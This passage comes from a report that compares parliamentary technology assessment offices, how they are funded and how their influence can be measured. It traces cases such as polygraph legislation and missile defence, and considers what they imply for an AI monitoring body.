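Budgets are the hardest entries to compare. The figure for POST leaves out accommodation, computing and training, which Parliament provides centrally, and EPTA warns that it is difficult to give an authoritative total. POST's *Reports and documents* lists no annual report after 2015/16. The older EPTA entries put the Norwegian office at about €1.1 million a year, the Danish one at €1.2 million and the Austrian one at €1.5 million. However, the Austrian institute earned roughly a third of its total from outside funders, and the Danish figure was the expected turnover of a foundation that has to find paying projects. Because these sums measure different things, dividing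 them by the number of reports would mean little.

Who can withdraw an office's funding affects its independence. Outside grants make an office less dependent on its parliament but more dependent on the funders of its projects. The Danish foundation planned for this with rules meant to keep its work independent of its funders, and with separate companies for some kinds of business. POST is less dependent on outside funders, but its output would shrink if research bodies stopped paying for doctoral placements.

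The offices differ more in their access to evidence than in their funding. Most rely on published research, interviews and reports that they commission. OPECST can demand state documents, as OTA could, but such powers mainly cover information held by governments. None of the offices in the table has routine access to information held by private developers.

### Whether closeness or distance brings influence

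POST began as a charity outside Parliament and later moved inside. Its first director, Michael Norton, worked there under both arrangements and thought the experience confirmed the value of being close to the people POST served. Officials who share a building with members hear about problems early and can answer informally. Bennett supports the point with a 2023 systematic review, by Mathieu Ouimet and colleagues, of research on how legislatures use evidence. Studies in this field show that legislators are more likely to use evidence from a provider they know and trust.

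Enzing and colleagues took a different view in *Technology Across Borders* (2012), a study for the European Parliament. They argued that independent organisations such as TA-SWISS had the most visible effects on what people knew and thought, and that offices that worked with the media were particularly good at interesting legislators. On this view, a legislator may take more notice of a report because constituents and journalists are already talking about it.

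Enzing and colleagues also saw the involvement of legislators as an important route to influence. In 2001, Ahti Salo and Osmo Kuusi called such involvement "desirable, if not indispensable", but warned that people may doubt an office's impartiality and methods if it seems too close to politicians. Both sides accept that legislators must care about the work, but they differ over whether an office can best achieve this from within the legislature or through public debate.

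The two sides disagree partly because they count different things as evidence of influence. An office that works in public leaves visible traces, such as press articles and citizens' meetings, while one that answers a member's question in confidence may leave none. Judging by visible effects therefore favours TA-SWISS, and asking insiders how useful they find their own access favours POST.

A comparison of the British, French and Swiss offices, published in 2017, found that they had different ideas of success. Some stressed use by members of parliament, others visibility in the media, and their working methods matched these aims. The comparison drew on interviews with representatives of the offices and on their public documents. It covered where each office sat, how it found questions, what it published and how it produced its publications. One of the four authors had also spent nine months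 on secondment at POST, the British office, and made exploratory visits to the other two.

That finding makes a simple ranking impossible, since an office that tries to inform voters has not failed if few members quote it. The researchers were right to treat their conclusions as hypotheses. They interviewed people from the offices, who had a strong incentive to believe in their own model, and the researchers knew POST far better than the other two. They did not measure whether any of the three had changed a decision.

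The offices also combine different kinds of closeness to parliament. POST is inside Parliament, but its staff largely shape its programme. Politicians choose every major topic for TAB, which is outside parliament, and meet its leaders monthly. OPECST's members control both the questions and the conclusions, while TA-SWISS controls its own topics and the publication of its results. A parliament could therefore have the benefits of regular contact without letting its members edit the findings. Grunwald, who heads TAB and so is not an independent judge of it, credits its success to a similar division, in which politicians choose the questions and scientists answer them. This arrangement is consistent with the theory of salience and credibility.

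The German division also has a drawback. If politicians choose all the questions, nobody may ask about a hazard that embarrasses every party or that no party has noticed. TAB partly makes up for this by scanning for new developments on its own initiative. GAO's head can open a study without a request, and the Rathenau Instituut and TA-SWISS set their own programmes. The freedom to start an investigation is probably more valuable to an AI monitoring body than to an office that mainly prepares debates.

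### What comparison cannot settle

There are too few offices to separate the effects of their features. EPTA counts 23 members and Grunwald counts 25, and several of those are parliamentary committees or research services that do technology assessment as only part of their work. The table above compares eight features, and if each had only two settings, there would be 256 possible designs, about ten for every office in the network. Most of these designs have never existed, and few pairs of offices differ in only one feature.

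An office's features also tend to vary with its country's political system. Swiss voters can decide national laws by referendum, which gives an office there a strong reason to address the public. The German government normally has a majority in the Bundestag's committees, so the opposition needs a consensus rule more than it would in the US Congress, where the president's party may control neither house. If TA-SWISS has more effect on public opinion than TAB, the cause may be its independence, its citizen projects or the referendums. The same design might therefore have a different effect in a country without such referendums.

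Parliaments' reasons for choosing a design can also affect how influential their offices become. A parliament that already wants independent advice is likely to pay for a larger office and give it better access. Its members may then use the office's reports more, but they might have done the same with almost any competent office. Comparing one office before and after a change would avoid differences between countries, but other things often change at the same time. When POST became part of Parliament, for example, its funding also changed from charitable to public.

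The 2017 comparison proposed placing social scientists in several parliaments for long periods, with a common method of interviews, surveys, observation and document analysis. They would track advice from every source, not only from the assessment offices. This would at least let people outside the offices judge their influence by the same standard in each country.

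## Surveys of legislators and counts of citations

From 2013, POST and University College London studied how people in the UK Parliament used research. Most technology assessment offices have settled for cheaper methods. They ask users whether the work helps them, or they count readers, citations and requests.

### What legislators say about the advice they get

In 2009, POST surveyed parliamentarians about its briefings, called POSTnotes. More than 80% of a sample of 50 had used them more than once in the past year, according to EPTA. One MP called them impartial, clear and "just the right length". But the threshold for use was low, since a member who had skimmed two briefings in twelve months counted as a user. The figure also doesn't show what members did with the briefings.

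In early 2014 STOA, the European Parliament's technology assessment office, surveyed the 15 members then on its panel and a sample of the Parliament's staff. The members strongly agreed that they needed impartial scientific information and regarded STOA as a credible source. They also thought it could improve its information and formats and do more to promote its work to members outside the panel. The survey didn't include those other members, who numbered more than 700 and whose views would have been more informative.

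The Westminster study was much more thorough. For *The Role of Research in the UK Parliament* (2017), Kenny, Rose and colleagues surveyed 125 people and interviewed 62 (157 in total, as some did both). They also followed two select committees and two bills, and sat in on meetings that outsiders rarely see. They could not survey peers because of a change of leadership in the House of Lords. Only 24 of the 125 survey respondents were MPs, and more than half were parliamentary staff.

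The team asked 85 people, 11 of them MPs, whether research had been useful in the past year, and 83 agreed that it had. Few people in Parliament would want to say no, and respondents used the word "research" for almost any kind of information.

The team also asked 107 people to choose, from 15 options, the sources they used most regularly. Five of 23 MPs chose POST, as did four of 32 MPs' staff and seven of 52 parliamentary staff, while 78% of both the MPs and their staff chose the House of Commons Library. This is consistent with the 2009 survey, because a member can read two POSTnotes a year and still rely mainly on the Library. Members also receive POSTnotes in information packs before debates, so some may read POST's work without thinking of POST as a source.

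Members may lose track of where they learned something. Dutch members told researchers in 2025 that they had plenty of information but found the flow hard to manage.

### What 50 answers can establish

Suppose POST had picked the 50 people in its survey at random, and exactly 40 of them used POSTnotes. The standard error of a share *p* in a sample of *n* people is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 5.7 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, about 11 points, which gives a range from 69% to 91%. That would be good evidence that most members used POSTnotes.

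This margin accounts only for random sampling error, and it is valid only if everyone POST picked answered. EPTA does not explain how POST found its 50 respondents or how many members declined. Members who liked the briefings were probably more willing to answer questions about them. The two Houses had 1,452 eligible members in 2017, so the respondents were 3.4% of the membership, and the true figure for all members depends almost entirely on the other 1,402.

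| Share of users among the 1,402 others | Share of users among all 1,452 members |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| 30% | 32% |
| 50% | 51% |
| 80% | 80% |
| All | 99% |

POST's mailing list offers a rough check. About 220 MPs and 170 peers, or 27% of all members, had asked to receive every POSTnote. The share who used them could be higher, because other members picked up copies in the parliamentary libraries, or lower, because people don't read everything they subscribe to.

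A larger survey of volunteers would reduce the 11-point margin but not the bias from non-response. POST could have done better by choosing 60 members at random and following up until 50 had answered. If 40 of those 50 used the briefings, the share of users among the 60 would be between 67% and 83%, depending on how many of the other ten used them. Random error would widen that range, but the survey would still show that the briefings were widely read.

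The later finding about MPs is imprecise because it rests on only 23 of them, five of whom were users. Even if those 23 were a random sample, the share of users among all MPs could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 42%.

### How offices count citations

Citation counts don't depend on people answering a survey. The Dutch Rathenau Instituut keeps detailed counts, and an outside committee's report, *Evaluatie Rathenau Instituut 2017-2022* (Evaluatiecommissie Rathenau Instituut, 2023), includes three years of them.

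| Rathenau Instituut | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports published | 25 | 14 | 10 |
| Mentions in official parliamentary papers | 532 | 584 | 256 |
| Letters and reports to parliament citing its publications | 143 | 148 | 85 |
| Debates in which speakers used its work in argument | 26 | 9 | 14 |
| Mentions in the media | 540 | 423 | 258 |
| Downloads from its website | 16,442 | 16,435 | 14,360 |

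The mentions come from the Dutch government's database of official publications. Anyone can repeat a search for the institute's name, but the results will include papers that don't draw on any of its studies. On 30 September 2025, for example, the lower house agreed to ask the institute to study algorithms and interference in elections. The record of that decision, the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming brief Verzoek aan het Rathenau Instituut inzake een onderzoek naar algoritmen* (2025), has the institute's name in its title, so a simple search would count it as a mention, although the institute had not yet reported anything. Counting the debates in which speakers relied on a study takes more work, because somebody has to read the speeches and judge how the speakers used the study.

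These two counts moved in opposite directions. Between 2020 and 2021, mentions rose by 10%, while debates that used the institute's work in argument fell from 26 to 9. In 2022, mentions fell by more than half and those debates rose to 14. An evaluator with only one of these counts could have called 2021 a good or bad year, depending on which one they had. The debate figures are so small that one controversial bill could account for much of the change.

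Searches also miss any use that leaves the source unnamed. TAB, the German office, told EPTA that proposed laws never quote the sources that may have inspired them, and STOA said that legislation seldom does. A count of citations in bills would therefore be near zero, however much the drafters had relied on an office. Other legislative papers cite sources only somewhat more often. Kenny and colleagues note an earlier study's finding that less than half of the legislative materials on obesity bills in Minnesota cited evidence.

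Records can also conflict with what people report. Of the 52 parliamentary staff at Westminster, 47 named academic research among their regular sources. But Kenny and colleagues counted the evidence that four committees had received and found that universities had supplied little of it. Charities and other non-profit bodies usually supplied the largest share. Staff may have used academic work mainly for background briefings. The count also covers the evidence submitted rather than the evidence read, and one peer said that committee members "do not read all of the written evidence".

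### When a citation follows the decision

People at Westminster used research to question ministers and form opinions, but also to back views they already held, look well informed and score points against opponents. The systematic review that Bennett cites separates three uses of evidence: instrumental (to help make a decision), conceptual (to help think about an issue) and symbolic (to serve a political or strategic aim). Any of the three can produce the same sentence in the record of a debate.

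A citation count would treat two examples from Rathenau Instituut's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) as equal, although the institute seems to have had more influence in the second. In January 2025, Ines Kostić of the Party for the Animals cited the institute and two other bodies when calling for more public involvement in policy on animal experiments. A member of that party would probably have wanted this anyway. The same month, members of the liberal party D66 took up the institute's argument that research budgets need long-term stability and asked the minister how the new coalition agreement would affect it. Their question seems to have come from the institute's report.

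Ministers' replies are open to similar doubts. In a master's thesis, Arts (2024) studied the WRR, a scientific council that advises the Dutch government. The cabinet mostly agreed with the council's reports in its replies, which Arts took as a sign of strong influence, but members of parliament hardly cited the reports in debates. The council may have persuaded ministers without attracting much notice in parliament, or it may have recommended what ministers already planned to do. We can't tell which without knowing what ministers intended before they read the reports. An AI monitoring body could collect this kind of evidence by recording a developer's release plans before and after it delivers a finding.

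### Downloads and requests

Downloads mostly measure interest from people outside parliament. POSTnotes usually accounted for about a third of all downloads from the UK Parliament's website, which EPTA lists as evidence of impact outside Parliament. The Rathenau Instituut's 14,360 downloads in 2022 would be 64 for each of the 225 members of the two Dutch houses, so other people must have made most of them. Downloads held steady between 2020 and 2021 while the number of new reports fell from 25 to 14, presumably because people kept reading older ones.

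Requests at least come from legislators. In one round, the Bundestag proposed close to 70 topics and TAB had room for 12. TAB regards the excess as a sign that members welcome its advice, which is reasonable, since members who thought the reports worthless would be unlikely to ask for more. But proposing a topic takes almost no effort, and a party might do it to draw attention to the topic or to put off a decision until the report arrives. The excess also depends on TAB's capacity. If the Bundestag doubled TAB's staff, unmet demand would fall even if members valued the work just as much.

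Payment is a stricter test of demand. Outside funders paid the Rathenau Instituut €1.1 million in 2025, equal to 18% of its basic grant, up from 14% in 2024. But the money came from sources including ministries, research funders and the EU, so it is weak evidence of what members of parliament want.

The table below relates each measure to the three kinds of influence. None of these measures has a comparison group, unlike the experiments on legislators.

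| Measure | Raising knowledge | Forming opinions | Initiating action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Surveys of members** | Yes, by members' own account | Only if researchers ask about views before and after reading | Weakly, since members may misremember why they acted |
| **Citations in debates** | Suggest that the speaker knew of the study | Cannot separate new views from old ones | No |
| **Citations in committee papers and ministers' letters** | Suggest that the writer knew of the study | Weakly, if the writer explains a change of view | Sometimes, if the writer commits to a step and credits the study |
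| **Citations in bills** | Too rare to use | Too rare to use | Would be good evidence, but drafters seldom name sources |
| **Downloads** | Show possible readers, mostly unidentified | No | No |
| **Requests for studies** | No, because the request comes before the report | No | No, though they show what members want on the agenda |

### Offices that assess themselves

The offices produced most of these figures themselves. POST's archive of its own evaluations includes the 2009 survey and nothing newer than 2019. Three of the five people who wrote the Westminster study had worked for POST, one of them as its director. The study still reported that few people relied on POST regularly, which counts in its favour. The University of Reading's *Expertise welcome in policy making but gaps between what academics are giving* reports that a later head of POST said the findings had helped shape the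 office's strategy. By then POST had a unit to connect academics with parliamentary staff. This is a clearer case of research changing what an organisation does than anything in the usage figures, but the organisation was POST itself.

An outside evaluation may also depend heavily on the office it evaluates. The Dutch education ministry commissions an evaluation of the Rathenau Instituut every five years, as the institute's founding rules require. The committee that reported in 2023 worked from the institute's self-assessment, more than fifty attached documents and a one-day visit. It interviewed only five outside stakeholders, because the institute had already paid a consultancy, Berenschot, for a large stakeholder survey. Berenschot also supplied the committee's secretary and drafted its report. One of the five had been the institute's interim director. None was a sitting member of parliament,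 although one committee member had been in the lower house until 2021.

The committee judged the Rathenau Instituut's impact very favourably, but warned that quantity alone does not guarantee a contribution to debate and advised the institute to assess its impact qualitatively as well. The institute has since agreed to a review every two years, in which outside scientists and users of its work judge a selection of its studies. It describes this as a review of quality, so the review may not show whether anyone acted on the studies.

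## Histories of reports and the decisions that followed

Researchers can study a report's influence by following it to one decision and checking each step in between, a method political scientists call process tracing. Surveys and citation counts cover many reports at once but rarely explain any single decision.

OTA described its influence as a sequence from a report's release to press coverage and then to hearings, briefings and legislation. Process tracing requires more exact steps. Someone with power over the decision must have known the findings and changed an argument, a vote or a draft because of them, and that change must have survived until the decision was final. The researcher looks for evidence of each step, and for signs that other people would have brought about the same decision anyway.

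If a report influenced a decision, certain evidence must exist, such as a publication date before the decision. Failing this "hoop test" rules out the claim of influence, but passing it is only weak support. Other evidence would be surprising unless the report mattered, such as an unusual calculation from the report that reappears in the committee's papers. Finding this kind of "smoking gun" strongly supports the claim, while not finding one barely weakens it.

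The strength of a piece of evidence depends on a ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the report mattered) ÷ P(evidence if it did not)

Suppose a researcher starts at even odds that a report mattered, then finds a speech praising it. Politicians often praise reports that agree with them, so the probability of finding such a speech might be 0.8 if the report mattered and 0.6 if it didn't. The speech would then raise the chance that the report mattered only from 50% to 57%. For a calculation copied from the report, the probabilities might be 0.3 and 0.03, which would raise the chance from 50% to 91%. These numbers are invented, and real cases seldom allow such precision, but they show why one odd detail can be stronger evidence than many citations.

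Each case below includes a grade for the link between the report and the decision. The link is strong if records cover every step from one to the other and other pressures do not readily explain the decision. It is moderate if people used the report to shape the decision but might have reached much the same result without it. It is weak if little more than timing and subject connect the two, and absent if decision-makers acted contrary to the report.

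### Lie detectors at work

A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart activity and sweating while an examiner asks questions and infers from the reactions whether the person is lying. In February 1983 the House Committee on Government Operations was concerned about federal plans to use polygraphs more widely and asked OTA whether the evidence supported those plans. The next month President Reagan authorised agencies to require tests when investigating leaks. In October his administration extended the policy to routine screening of staff with access to highly classified information.

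OTA published *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* in November 1983, nine months after the request. Its staff reviewed ten field studies of criminal investigations and fourteen simulations rather than running experiments. On average, examiners in the field studies correctly identified 86% of guilty people and wrongly judged 19% of innocent people deceptive. That error rate for innocent people ranged from zero in one study to 75% in another, so OTA declined to give a single figure for accuracy. It concluded that tests about a specific crime did better than chance. It found almost no relevant research on screening, where there is usually no particular crime to ask about.

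The memorandum's chapter of *Conclusions* also explained why screening would go wrong even with a good test. If a share *p* of the people tested are guilty, and the test is right about a share *v* of both the guilty and the innocent, then the share of accused people who are really guilty is

*pv* / (*pv* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *v*))

OTA supposed that 50 employees in 1,000 were guilty and that the test was right 95% of the time. The test would catch about 47 of them and accuse about 47 innocent people, so half the accusations would be false. With one guilty person in 1,000, a rate OTA considered typical of security screening, the test would accuse about 50 innocent people for each guilty one.

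The law that followed, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, dealt with different employees. It stopped most private employers from using lie detectors but exempted government employers. According to a labour law journal article, *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (Cross, 1989), it ended about 85% of the tests then given. *Science and Congress*, a history of OTA in The New Atlantis, says that Congress acted "in no small part" on OTA's findings.

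Legislators knew the findings. In the House debate of November 1987, printed in the Congressional Record's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act* (1987), supporters of a ban cited OTA on the lack of evidence that screening worked. Steve Gunderson, who led the opposition, cited its finding that polygraph tests had some value in investigating specific crimes. Both sides had read OTA correctly, but each may have chosen its position before consulting the findings.

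OTA's arithmetic left a clearer trace. In its report on the *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988), the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources warned that even a test with 95% accuracy would label 47 innocent people in every 1,000 people tested as guilty. The example matches OTA's, including the rounding, but omits the assumption on which the figure depends, that 5% of the people tested were guilty. The committee did not credit OTA at that point, so a search for OTA's name would have missed the passage. In the House, Nielson of Utah, a former professor of statistics, used OTA's companion example of a test with 90% accuracy. Staff for the committee and for Nielson could have picked up the numbers from a witness or a lobby group, but it seems unlikely that the numbers matched OTA's by coincidence.

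The law's provisions also fit OTA's analysis. The House had voted to ban nearly all private testing, with exemptions for two industries. The Senate committee instead sorted tests by the evidence behind them. Its bill banned random testing and the screening of job applicants, but let employers ask for a test after a specific loss, under strict conditions and never as the only ground for punishing someone. OTA had drawn the same line between screening and specific incidents, and had criticized earlier reviews for not drawing it. The final Act kept the exception for specific incidents and also exempted some industries.

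But many others wanted a law. Members of Congress had introduced almost 50 bills on the subject since the early 1970s. The American Medical Association and the American Psychological Association had questioned the tests, unions and civil liberties groups opposed them, and twelve states already prohibited most private employers from asking for them. Jack Brooks, whose committee requested the study, told the House that the committee had already recommended against government screening in four reports. Business opposition also offers a simpler explanation for where the Senate drew the line. Bankers, restaurants and shopkeepers had fought the House bill but accepted the Senate's, which let them keep investigating thefts.

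The link between OTA's work and the ban is moderate, because Congress would probably have restricted the tests eventually without it. The link to the form of the law is closer to strong, because senators needed a compromise position and OTA had given them one they could defend on scientific grounds.

### The same findings and the government's own staff

OTA had no effect on polygraph testing of government employees, the subject of the original request. The requesting committee discussed the study in a House Committee on Government Operations report on the new policy, but Congress kept supporting polygraph tests for national security. Darden of Georgia, who opposed the bill on private employers, reminded the House that 345 members had backed such tests earlier in 1987.

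Twelve years later, in October 1999, Congress went further and ordered polygraph tests at the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, expanding a programme that covered about 800 employees to 13,000. The following year it raised the number to about 20,000, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). If one in 1,000 of those employees were a spy and the test were right 95% of the time, it would catch 19 of the 20 spies and accuse 999 innocent people, a result that follows from reasoning OTA had published in 1983.

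This is an unusually clear case of a good report that changed nothing, because the same House had the same study when it made both decisions. In 1987 it restricted polygraph tests by shopkeepers but endorsed their use by intelligence agencies. The quality of the advice cannot explain the different outcomes. The main difference between the cases was who wanted the tests. A shop assistants' union could argue against a shopkeeper on fairly equal terms, but few members of the House wanted to be seen taking a tool away from the intelligence agencies. *Senate Passage of Polygraph Legislation* (1988), a CIA memorandum written after the Senate passed its bill by 69 votes to 27, noted that negotiators could still address any remaining concerns about the agency's exemptions.

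The agencies also made arguments that OTA could not test. The CIA told OTA that it had classified research supporting its use of polygraphs, which OTA did not review. The National Security Agency valued what employees admitted before and after the test more than the readings themselves. That was a claim about usefulness, and OTA had assessed only scientific validity, as the committee had asked. In the debate, Brooks tried to answer the claim by pointing out that the rack and the dunking stool had been useful in the same way. OTA had answered its narrow question clearly, but defenders of the tests argued from usefulness instead.

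There is no link to the decisions of 1999 and 2000. But employees at the weapons laboratories kept objecting, and in 2001 Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence again. In 2002 the Academy also questioned the use of polygraphs for screening. In October 2006 the Energy Department stopped testing applicants and staff unless it had a specific reason, and said its new rules were more in line with the Academy's recommendations (Congressional Research Service, 2007). Much the same scientific finding had an effect once an organised group inside the department was pushing for change, though the change still took four years.

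### Missile defence and the Pentagon's objection

In March 1983 Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). OTA expected Congress to ask about it and hired the physicist Ashton Carter to study weapons such as lasers that might destroy missiles from space. When the work was half done, Senators Larry Pressler, a Republican, and Paul Tsongas, a Democrat, asked OTA to publish it before a hearing in April 1984. In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984), Carter concluded that the prospect of a successful defence was too remote to be "the basis of public expectation or national policy".

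Warner (1984), an opponent of the paper, gives the fullest account of the row that followed in *Reassessing the Office of Technology*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation. On 4 June the deputy defence secretary, William Taft, asked OTA to withdraw the paper over alleged errors. OTA's director, John Gibbons, sent it with the Pentagon's criticisms to three reviewers: the physicist Charles Townes, a retired air force general and a former under-secretary of defence. All three told him not to withdraw it, and he didn't.

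Warner objected that none of the reviewers was sympathetic to missile defence, and that OTA's bipartisan board had never approved the paper. The director needed the board's permission to spend $30,000 or more, and the paper had cost $29,700. Warner's criticism was partly fair, because Carter's paper had no advisory panel, and journalists and politicians quoted one contractor's analysis as OTA's official view. OTA's usual procedure would have taken longer, and the paper would probably have missed the hearing, but it would have been harder to attack.

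Taft's letter is better evidence that the paper influenced the debate than citations would be, because senior officials seldom demand the withdrawal of a document they expect Congress to ignore. The Pentagon also had no reason to exaggerate the paper's importance, as OTA did.

OTA's effect on the budget is much less certain than its effect on the debate. Congress gave SDI $3.5 billion for the 1987 financial year. The administration had asked for $4.8 billion according to The Scientist's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast*, or $5.35 billion according to Physics Today, so the cut was either 27% or 35%. But the programme had started in January 1984 with roughly $1 billion of existing projects. Its budget more than tripled while OTA was publishing its doubts, so at most OTA helped to slow the growth.

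Congress was also hearing the same doubts from elsewhere. The Congressional Budget Office's *Analysis of the Costs of the Administration's Strategic Defense Initiative 1985-1989* came out a month after Carter's paper. The American Physical Society (APS) then produced its own study, *The Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*. An opinion piece in *The Scientist* that was critical of SDI attributed the cuts partly to anger in Congress at the administration's new reading of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The institutions also shared technical advisers. Townes, who had reviewed Carter's paper, was on the APS study's review committee. So was Michael May of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, who also joined the advisory panel for OTA's last report on the subject. Senators may therefore have heard the same physicist's argument through two institutions.

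OTA's second report, *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), came out in time to affect the 1987 budget, but its third, *SDI* (1988), came out too late. Congress had ordered the third report by law and specifically required it to examine whether anyone could write the necessary software. *SDI* found that, on optimistic assumptions, a first system might destroy anywhere from a few warheads to "a modest fraction" of them, and that nobody could test the software realistically. The Los Angeles Times article *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* reported its warning that the system would probably fail catastrophically the first time it was used. According to The New Atlantis, the report gave Democrats arguments for scaling back the programme. It may have, but Congress had made its deep cut for 1987 long before, and The Scientist had already predicted another for 1988, so the report can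 only have reinforced a policy that was under way.

So the link to the public debate is strong, and the link to the budget is weak.

OTA's access to secrets in this case is also relevant to AI. Carter held a high security clearance and spent three days at the Livermore laboratory, where scientists briefed him on an experimental X-ray laser. Few outside critics could have checked the programme's claims as closely. But OTA then needed the Defense Department's agreement to publish. It delivered the classified version of its third report in August 1987, and negotiations over a public version lasted until the following March. Even then the department refused to clear the last three chapters, on how an enemy might defeat the system, so OTA printed only their tables of contents and main conclusions. It complained in the preface that the refusal "stifles rational public debate". An AI monitoring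 body that sees a developer's confidential data could face the same problem unless it settles the terms of publication before it starts work.

### Three cases with shared or uncertain credit

In 1994 OTA examined a plan by the Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions, to spend more than $1 billion on new computers. It judged the upgrade sound but said the agency had not thought enough about how the computers would improve its service. According to The New Atlantis, Congress worked from OTA's options and saved several hundred million dollars. The study cost about half a million. However, auditors at GAO had already pointed out several problems with the plan, and The New Atlantis does not explain which option led to which saving, so the evidence that OTA's report led to the savings is moderate at best. Budget papers from before and after the report could settle the question.

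In EPTA's comparative table, the Dutch Rathenau Instituut describes *Emerging Markets of Body Materials*, its study of the trade in human body materials, as one of its obvious successes. Newspapers and late-night talk shows covered the subject, and parliament held a round table. A documentary on one part of the subject, *Baby for Sale*, led the cabinet to adopt a formal position. Government bodies then began work on the legal issues the study had raised, and the institute's researchers helped them as experts.

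Each of these steps is plausible, and together they form a more complete chain than most offices offer. But the account comes entirely from the institute and ends while officials were still working on the law. The institute also credits the documentary, rather than the report, with the most important step. The documentary may have influenced ministers who would never have opened the report, although it might not have been made without the report. The report is probably linked strongly to the issue reaching the agenda but only weakly to legislation.

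Britain's approval of mitochondrial donation in 2015 is much better documented, and many more groups can claim credit for it. The fertility regulator convened an expert panel that reviewed the science three times between 2011 and 2014. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, considered the ethics in 2012, and POST published a briefing in 2013. Ministers consulted the public and drafted regulations, while research charities and affected families campaigned for them. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128.

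The regulator's reviews are strongly linked to the decision, because ministers had asked for them in order to decide whether the technique was safe enough to allow. POST's briefing may have helped members follow a difficult debate, but it is hard to argue that the vote would have gone differently without it.

| Report and decision | Best evidence of a link | Main rival explanation | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
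| **OTA on polygraphs; limits on private employers, 1988** | OTA's own worked example in a Senate report | Unions, state laws and almost 50 earlier bills | Moderate; close to strong for the law's form |
| **OTA on polygraphs; screening of federal staff, 1999–2000** | None, since Congress expanded screening | – | Absent |
| **OTA on missile defence; cut to the 1987 budget** | The Pentagon's request to withdraw a paper | Other expert studies and a treaty dispute | Strong for debate, weak for budget |
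| **OTA on Social Security computers; savings after 1994** | A historian's account | GAO's earlier criticism | Moderate at best |
| **Rathenau Instituut on body materials; Dutch cabinet position** | The institute's own account | The documentary and press coverage | Strong for agenda, weak for law |
| **Several advisers on mitochondrial donation; UK approval, 2015** | Ministers requested the safety reviews | Campaigns by families and charities | Strong for the regulator, weak for POST |

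### What the successes have in common

In the better cases, a decision was already pending. Congress had been arguing about polygraphs for years, and British ministers could not lay their regulations before Parliament without evidence on safety. This supports the theory that advice must arrive when a decision is being made. It offers less support for the hope that an early warning will prompt a decision by itself. The Dutch study seems to be the exception, though television helped the institute in that case.

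The useful findings also assessed the parts of a subject separately. OTA found that polygraphs were unsupported for screening but somewhat informative after a theft, and that distinction helped people write a law. A blanket finding that polygraphs are unreliable would have helped one side in the 1987 debate. An AI monitoring body might similarly do more by identifying which uses of a model, or which safeguards, the evidence supports than by giving the model a single rating.

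Allies seem to have mattered most. OTA's evidence on polygraphs was equally good for shop assistants and for weapons scientists, and Congress had it in both cases. Congress followed it for shop assistants, where organised groups wanted the same outcome, but not for weapons scientists, where the most powerful interested parties wanted the opposite. This is one comparison in one country, and national security is a special subject. But frontier AI is increasingly a matter of national security too, so the weapons scientists' case may be the better guide for an AI monitoring body.

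All these patterns come from a biased sample. Nobody has traced a random selection of reports, and people write about the ones that seem to have worked. OTA put out more than 700 publications, and The New Atlantis, though favorable to OTA, concedes that many were forgettable. If none of them had any influence, but Congress happened within a few years to do roughly what one in twenty had suggested, OTA would still have at least 35 apparent successes.

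The offices' own lists are selective. In EPTA's table, no office names a report of its own that failed. POST mentions its briefing on rare earth metals, which informed a select committee's inquiry into mineral supplies, but does not say whether the inquiry led to anything. Besides its work on body materials, the Rathenau Instituut lists as a success a study which found that favouring certain research fields had not improved the Netherlands' international standing in them. The institute reports that the study led to a strong debate among researchers. That is resonance rather than a changed decision, though resonance may be all the institute wanted.

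An office could remedy this fairly cheaply by drawing ten reports a year at random and paying an outsider to trace what became of them, including the forgotten ones. Choosing the sample before anyone knows the outcomes would also stop the office from steering the outsider towards its favourites.

### The offices' own reports on AI

The offices were fairly quick to write about generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. TAB completed a background paper on ChatGPT in April 2023 for the Bundestag's research committee, which held a public discussion with experts on the subject that month. GAO published a two-page briefing in June 2023 and longer assessments in 2024 and 2025. The Rathenau Instituut reported on generative AI in December 2023, POST on AI policy in January 2024 and OPECST on ChatGPT and its successors in November 2024. EPTA's members also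 compiled a joint report on AI and democracy in 2024.

The EU's AI Act is the obvious European decision to trace. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on it in December 2023, and it came into force in August 2024. STOA, the Parliament's own office, had published studies of AI ethics and of AI and data protection in 2020, early enough to affect even the proposal. But in an example of Collingridge's dilemma, they came too early to deal with ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models near the end in response to it. TAB's paper appeared while the Parliament was still settling its position on such models, but its readers were members of the Bundestag, who had no vote on the text. OPECST's report came out after the Act was in force, so it fails the hoop test for the law, though it could still affect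 how France applied the Act.

When POST and GAO published their reports, neither the British government nor the leaders of Congress had a general AI law close to a vote. The reports may well have improved members' questions to ministers and officials, but there was no comparable decision for them to influence, so the grade has to be weak.

The Rathenau Instituut's study has the shortest path to a decision. The Dutch interior ministry requested it while the government was preparing its position on generative AI, and the government published that position in January 2024, a month after the study. With only a month between them, officials had probably drafted much of the position before the study came out. Comparing drafts from before and after December would show whether the study changed anything. Until someone does that, the evidence that it influenced the position is moderate at most.

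None of the offices is known to have tested a model before its release, and they relied on whatever internal results developers chose to disclose. This limited GAO's 2025 assessment of the environmental effects of generative AI, which found that developers generally did not report details of the energy and water their models used. GAO had no power to audit the companies, whereas OTA's contractor had been able to enter the weapons laboratory forty years earlier.

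## What happened when offices were closed, moved or rebuilt

When a legislature closes or moves an office, all of the office's work changes at once. Comparing the years before and after should in principle show what the office contributed, whereas a case history follows only one report. Such changes are the closest thing the field has to experiments on whole offices. Britain brought POST into Parliament in 1992, Congress closed OTA in 1995, and Denmark stopped funding its office in 2012.

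### What a fair comparison would need

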